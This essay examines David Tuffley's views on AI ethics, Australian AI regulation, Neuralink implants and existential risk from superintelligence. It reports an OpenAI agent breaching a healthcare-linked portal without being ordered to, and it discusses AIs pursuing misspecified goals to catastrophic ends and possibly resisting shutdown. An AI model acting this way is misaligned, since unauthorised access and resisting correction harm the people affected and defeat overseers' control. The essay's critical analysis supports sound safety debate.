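The Australian government also had trouble with free speech when it tried to regulate misinformation. Roberts, Morris and Sorial (2025) explain in *Combatting mis and disinformation in the digital age* that its 2024 bill would have made digital platforms publish information about misinformation on their services, and that it provided for industry codes. The government dropped the bill after critics said it threatened freedom of expression, according to Global Voices. Tuffley's view of the bill is unknown. Searches found no article by him on deepfakes, misinformation or Australian AI law, though he also speaks on radio and television.

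### Guidelines for developers

Tuffley wanted developers to have detailed design principles as well as the three questions. He wanted the principles to reflect a consensus of everyone with a stake in AI, and he thought the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had made a good start. The IEEE is an association of technical professionals with around 420,000 members in 160 countries. Tuffley summarises its work under eight headings: general principles, embedding values in AI, research and design methods, the safety of very advanced AI, personal data, autonomous weapons, economic and humanitarian issues, and law.

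Tuffley calls these eight principles the "moral DNA" of AI, but several of them are only topics. Under law, for example, he writes that AI raises difficult problems such as liability for accidents with autonomous vehicles, but he doesn't tell developers what to do about them. His advice on values is more practical. He says developers should identify the norms of the community an AI system will affect, build them into the system, and check whether the result fits. But communities disagree, and some have norms that a universal code ought to reject. The German guidelines cover much less ground but are more useful to engineers, who can at least program a car to hit a fence rather than a person.

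### Legal responsibility and autonomous weapons

One of Tuffley's two proposals for the law was to extend the laws that apply to a person to cover that person's use of AI, because he regards the AI as an extension of its user. This works well for the deepfake, since someone who defames a rival with an AI-made video has still defamed them, but badly for a driverless taxi, whose passenger has no more control than a passenger on a bus. The German commission held the manufacturer and operator accountable for driverless vehicles, though not for every death. It compared collision-avoidance systems with airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates by mistake is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to reduce the risk.

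Tuffley also proposes making it illegal to program an AI to do harm, whether through negligence or on purpose. The part about negligence would probably matter more, since few developers want to hurt anyone. But the proposal needs a standard of care like the one for airbags, and Tuffley gives none. The ban on intentional harm is also complicated, because a car maker that programs its cars to hit one person when they would otherwise hit five has arguably designed them to do harm.

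Tuffley allows a possible exception for "narrowly constrained military applications". Armies couldn't have autonomous weapons without some exception, because weapons are made to do harm and their targets don't consent. But he doesn't explain what the constraints would be, and his wording could cover both a system that shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that chooses which people to kill. Elsewhere in the essay he wants humans "always in overall control" of AI helpers. If he applied that to weapons, it might rule out the drone, depending on how closely a commander has to supervise it. His summary of the IEEE heading doesn't clarify this, since it only notes that weapons raise additional ethical issues.

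### Australian regulation in late 2026

Australia still has no general AI law. It has relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance, including ethics principles from 2019 and a safety standard from 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, as ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* reports. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government again favoured voluntary guidance, with limited changes to existing laws.

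The government changed course on 15 July 2026, when Albanese used a speech at the University of Sydney to promise national standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". In the accompanying press release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton make their firmest commitments on large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently. They also promise artists and journalists control over the use of their work to train AI. Five days later the government listed its priorities for consumer safety, including a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance. This is close to Tuffley's ban on negligent development, but it would apply before anyone was hurt.

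In August Australia's Parliament set up a committee on AI, including deepfakes. In September the public learned that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can act on its own, had breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system in June. In October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI apologised and said it would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. It also added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model misuses the internet.

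That remedy suggests nobody at OpenAI ordered the breach. If so, Tuffley's ban on intentional harm would not apply, and a court would have to decide whether the company had been negligent. His principle about augmented people would not settle the matter either, because it assumes a user is directing the AI. Independent experts inside the company might at least have told the government sooner.

The committee's final report, in November, contains more than 40 recommendations. They include a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. They also include conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The government expects to bring its own standards to Parliament in early 2027.

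## Neuralink, merging with machines and the risk from superintelligence

Companies must satisfy a medical regulator before testing brain implants on people, which is more than most governments require of AI companies. Tuffley approves of this caution. In a 2021 article for The Conversation, he welcomed the implant that Elon Musk's company Neuralink was developing but wanted strong safeguards. He also discussed Musk's fear that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, could destroy humanity. Tuffley has usually treated that danger as distant and manageable.

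### How a monkey played Pong with an implant

A surgical robot implanted a coin-sized device called the Link in Pager, a nine-year-old macaque, with thin threads running to the neurons that control movement. Pager learned to play Pong with a joystick and got a sip of banana smoothie for each correct move. While he played, the Link recorded the electrical activity of those neurons, and Neuralink worked out which neurons went with which movements. Neuralink then disconnected the joystick, and Pager kept playing through the Link.

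A simple version of the software counts how often each neuron fires in a fraction of a second, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results to predict the hand's movement. Engineers choose the weights that make the predictions best match the joystick's actual movement. Once the predictions are good enough, the software can use them to move the paddle.

This method doesn't require anyone to know what Pager is thinking. Tuffley quotes an objection from Anna Wexler, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that neuroscience is "far from understanding how the mind works", let alone able to decode it. She is probably right, but her objection has limited force because a paralysed person can move a cursor without anyone decoding their mind.

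Tuffley writes that people with paralysis might control computers or artificial limbs, and that signals sent back to the brain might make a limb feel real. Neuralink also claimed that its technology could treat depression, addiction, blindness and deafness by stimulating parts of the brain. The Pong game is evidence only for controlling devices, because it involved reading signals from the brain and not sending any in. Tuffley's precedent for sending signals in is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into nerve signals. But it stimulates the hearing nerve rather than the brain, so its success isn't evidence that a brain implant can relieve depression.

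### Linking brains to AI and to each other

Tuffley also hopes the implants will benefit healthy people. A user could think a message and the implant would turn it into text. Brains could connect to AI on distant computers, which would multiply a person's intelligence on demand. Two people with implants could exchange in seconds images and ideas that would take minutes or hours to explain aloud.

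The first of these has partly come true, though not through Neuralink. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words per minute, although with a large vocabulary they got about one word in four wrong. They read the brain's signals to the muscles of speech, so they were still decoding movement. Exchanging ideas directly is much harder. Neuralink could check its predictions about Pager against a joystick, but no comparable device registers ideas, and two people's brains don't store the same idea in the same pattern of neurons. Wexler's objection applies here.

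The risks Tuffley names are also very different. Hackers might break into an implant and make it malfunction, which is an ordinary security problem except that it could kill the user. He also mentions the worry that a powerful AI could overwhelm the brain it was connected to and turn people into "an army of drones". That would require an implant that could control a person's decisions, which nobody knows how to build.

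Musk thinks people will eventually have to merge with AI to protect themselves from it, but the quotation Tuffley gives for this view is about very clever people refusing to believe that a computer could ever be as clever as they are. Even if Musk is right about them, it doesn't follow that merging would help. A faster connection gives someone quicker access to an AI system but no more control over it. It would also give a faulty or hostile system a route into the brain, which is the danger Tuffley has just described.

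His advice is to "hasten slowly". He says implants must be secure and easy to repair, replace and remove. He compares them with driverless cars, which he expected the public to use only once they were safe enough. He also says an implant must cause no harm to the brain "at any point", which is too strict because pushing threads into brain tissue damages some of it. Elsewhere in the article he asks for risks at "an acceptable level", a better standard because it can vary with the patient. Someone who can't move their arms may reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone who just wants to type faster.

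### Neuralink's human trials

In 2021 Tuffley reported Musk's plan to start human trials by the end of that year and guessed that they might aim to help someone walk again. He also wrote that Neuralink already had approval for "breakthrough device" testing, but that status only speeds up review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and doesn't allow a company to operate on anyone. After the FDA permitted human trials in May 2023, he returned to the subject that year in The Conversation's *The FDA finally approved Elon Musk's Neuralink chip for human trials*.

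Drawing on a Reuters investigation, Tuffley wrote that the FDA had worried that the battery might overheat, that surgeons might be unable to remove the device without damaging the brain, and that the threads, each about a quarter as wide as a human hair, might move after surgery. He couldn't say for certain that Neuralink had solved all these problems, but he took the approval as a sign that the company had at least satisfied the FDA.

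Neuralink announced its first human implant in January 2024, in a trial for people with paralysis. The Conversation's *Neuralink has put its first chip in a human brain* called this the start of a "decades-long clinical project". A scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Has Implanted Its First Chip in a Human Brain* disliked the company's habit of releasing results in pieces, without a paper, because "tomorrow it may stop working".

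The first recipient of Neuralink's implant, Noland Arbaugh, could play computer games by moving a cursor with his thoughts, but within weeks many of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain tissue and he lost some control. Neuralink changed its software to make better use of the remaining threads, and his performance recovered. So Tuffley was right to list moving threads among the risks, and the problem had not been solved when the FDA gave its approval.

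By early 2026 about twenty people with paralysis or similar conditions had joined Neuralink's trials, and they mostly used the implant to control computers. Brad Smith, who has motor neurone disease, has perhaps come closest to merging with AI. He has used a chatbot to suggest replies in conversation, which he then selects with a cursor. This helps him greatly, but anyone with a mouse can use a chatbot the same way. In 2023 Tuffley put Musk's claims about telepathy and enhanced intelligence in the "I'll believe it when I see it" category, and they still belong there.

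### Does a centaur still beat the best chess program?

Tuffley prefers partnership with AI to merging with it. In 2018 he credited the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov with observing that the best players are people working with AI, a combination known as a centaur. He repeated the claim in 2021 and added that the principle extends to every field AI is entering.

There was good evidence for this in 2005, when two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers. Programs had weaknesses then, and the winners were good at knowing when to trust each one.

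Programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and the claim was probably out of date by 2021. A centaur can match its program by copying every move. It does better only when the human correctly rejects a move, and there are now few positions where even a grandmaster could do that reliably. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, almost all games at the top level end in draws. These draws don't prove that the humans add nothing, but they suggest that any human advantage is small.

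This matters for Tuffley's argument that a partnership with AI could have a good future "as long as humans remain in control". An employer has a commercial reason to keep a human on the team while the human improves it. If the human only slows the machine down, that reason disappears, and human control depends on law or custom. Chess may exaggerate the problem, though, because its rules define winning. Even with a better diagnostic program, a doctor and patient still have to decide what a good result would be.

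### Malice and badly chosen goals

In the 2019 essay, Tuffley wrote that the warnings of Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking about existential risk "must be taken seriously". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He was more dismissive in an article by Griffith University, which contrasts his view with those of Gates and Musk and reports that he "doesn't think we need to worry".

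He also suggested, in 2019 and 2021, that Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" might be an attempt to scare the public so that governments would regulate AI. That may be so, but someone who believed the danger was real would also want governments to act, so we can infer little from the motive about whether the warning is true.

Tuffley wrote in 2019 that letting an AI develop malicious tendencies would be "an act of unbelievable folly". People do commit follies, especially when they are competing. The bigger difficulty is that an AI system can be dangerous without malice. In the essay's example, an AI running a furniture factory is told to make it as efficient as possible. It replaces the workers with robots, concludes that humans in general are inefficient, then exterminates them and turns the planet into a furniture factory.

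Tuffley replies that the people who set up such a system would have to be highly intelligent and yet "wilfully ignorant" of the obvious problems. He underestimates how hard it is to state a goal completely. Suppose a factory and a town share 100 units of electricity, and each unit the factory gets lets it make one more chair. If the goal counts only chairs, the best plan gives the factory all 100 units and the town none, although nobody told the system to harm the town. The designers can add the town's needs to the goal, but they also have to think of the river and everything else they care about. A more capable system can do more harm to whatever they forget.

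The example is an old one in the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which Tuffley cites, describes a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator. In a discussion reported by The Strategist, an Australian policy site, the computer scientist and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy imagined an AI that cools the planet so that its servers run better.

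Tuffley's hospital example is a stronger reply. An AI might manage the treatment of intensive care patients, but he thinks the hospital would be too afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity to let it make life-and-death decisions without medical staff. This defence doesn't need a perfect goal, because people can catch the system's mistakes. It works well when the staff understand what the AI is doing and can overrule it, but both conditions are in doubt with superintelligence. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described the problem as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

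The essay's technical safeguards don't settle this either. Tuffley compares software engineers with civil engineers, who can guarantee that a bridge will stand if they follow the right process. But civil engineers can calculate loads from the known properties of steel, while developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a trained model will do. He also recommends blockchain, which protects a record by storing copies on many computers, so that an attacker has to alter all of them. We can't use that record's security to judge whether the AI's goal was sensible.

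### Are the safeguards for nuclear technology a good model?

Tuffley considers nuclear technology a greater existential risk than AI. This was a reasonable judgement about the technology of 2019, when there were thousands of nuclear warheads and no superintelligence. Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne took a similar view in 2023, after many researchers and executives had signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* reports that Miller thought such talk vastly overstated AI's power. Neither comparison covers much more capable AI systems.

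Tuffley also argues that we can manage AI because we have managed dangerous technologies from fire to modern weapons without destroying ourselves. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if humanity had destroyed itself, nobody would be here to discuss the record. The nuclear record is also short. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1% every year, a level of risk nobody should accept, we would still have had a 48% chance of getting through the 74 years between Hiroshima and Tuffley's essay.

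In the 2021 article, he cites atomic energy as a technology for which people have built adequate safeguards. Many of those safeguards depend on physical materials. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, both are hard to produce, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure how much a declared facility holds. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone with access can copy. Kenneth Payne, writing in The Spectator about OpenAI's proposal for a similar agency for superintelligence, finds the analogy "tenuous". One of his reasons is that a nuclear explosion is a known event, whereas nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how it might emerge.

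Some of the nuclear model carries over to AI. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can find and count. They can also require companies to report accidents and admit inspectors, as Australia's parliamentary committee has proposed. But engineers improved nuclear power partly by studying its accidents, and even Chernobyl left most of the world unharmed. Learning from accidents may not work with a superintelligent AI, because a single accident could harm most of the world and the AI might resist being shut down.

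Tuffley ends the essay by arguing that we should press on with AI, because some natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a pandemic, is certain to threaten us with extinction eventually and AI is our best chance of surviving it. That may be true, but it is no reason to hurry. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century. Spending an extra twenty years making AI safe would add very little natural risk, and would be worth it even if it reduced the danger from AI only slightly.

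### How far away is general AI?

Tuffley was calm in 2018 partly because he believed general AI was "many decades away". In 2019 he again expected that AI would need decades before it could replace humans "in all of our idiosyncratic complexity". He gave no calculation for either estimate.

Many researchers would have agreed with him then, but forecasts have since shortened considerably. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the estimate was 2060. The Strategist reports that many experts now think general AI is only a few years away. In the discussion it covers, Yampolskiy and another speaker agreed that developers could build it mainly by using more computing power, without a technical breakthrough. The Ethics Centre's writer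 also gave up a timeline of generations for a much shorter one.

Tuffley's forecast hasn't failed yet, especially as he set a higher standard for general AI than most people do. But it is no longer a safe basis for planning. According to the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype*, AI models can now do in minutes some tasks that would take a skilled professional a full day. Tuffley's advice to hasten slowly also depends on having enough time. If general AI is five years away, governments need to start on the safeguards now.

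Recent surveys of risk don't support complacency either. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. They found that AI is a severe threat to national security, the financial sector and information technology, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). These findings don't predict extinction, and someone could accept them all and still think Tuffley is right about superintelligence. But they cast doubt on whether the risks of AI are "manageable".

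### The five experts of 2025

In October 2025, The Conversation asked five Australian academics whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no and two said yes (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk*).

Snoswell and Shafiabady disagree most clearly about the technology. Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology answered no because he thinks current systems rely on pattern matching, which is brittle and "incompatible with reasoned thought". Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University answered yes because leading models are rapidly gaining general abilities, which make large-scale misuse more likely and can erode human control. She also cited surveys in which machine learning researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome this century at about 5%. Snoswell's argument has aged badly, because it is hard to see how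 systems incapable of reasoned thought could do a professional's day of work. Brittleness is also little reassurance, because an unreliable system can do great damage if people put it in charge of something important.

Simon Coghlan of the University of Melbourne also answered no. He saw little evidence that a devastating superintelligence was coming soon, and said that language models lack reliable logical and factual understanding. He worried that talk of extinction would distract people from biased automated decisions, job losses and climate change. His concern about priorities is fair, but it doesn't reduce the risk from superintelligence.

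The other two experts gave opposite answers for similar reasons. Sarah Vivienne Bentley of CSIRO said no, because people write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is "human, not machine". Seyedali Mirjalili of Torrens University Australia said yes, but he too was more worried about people using AI to destroy civilisation than about AI taking over by itself. He feared an arms race and possibly an AI-driven world war. They differ mainly over whether a catastrophe that people cause with AI counts as a risk from AI.

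Tuffley's view of AI as a tool puts him closest to Bentley, who used the same word. On regulation, though, he has moved nearer to the two who answered yes. At the end of his 2023 article on Neuralink, he called for exhaustive testing and wrote that both brain implants and AI "must not be released to the public until proven to be safe". This is much stricter than his position in 2019, when he thought the risks should not unreasonably restrain AI's development. Taken literally, the 2023 requirement would keep every chatbot off the market, because no company can test every request a user might type. A company could, however, meet the requirements Shafiabady proposed, which are rigorous testing before release, independent evaluation and enforceable limits.
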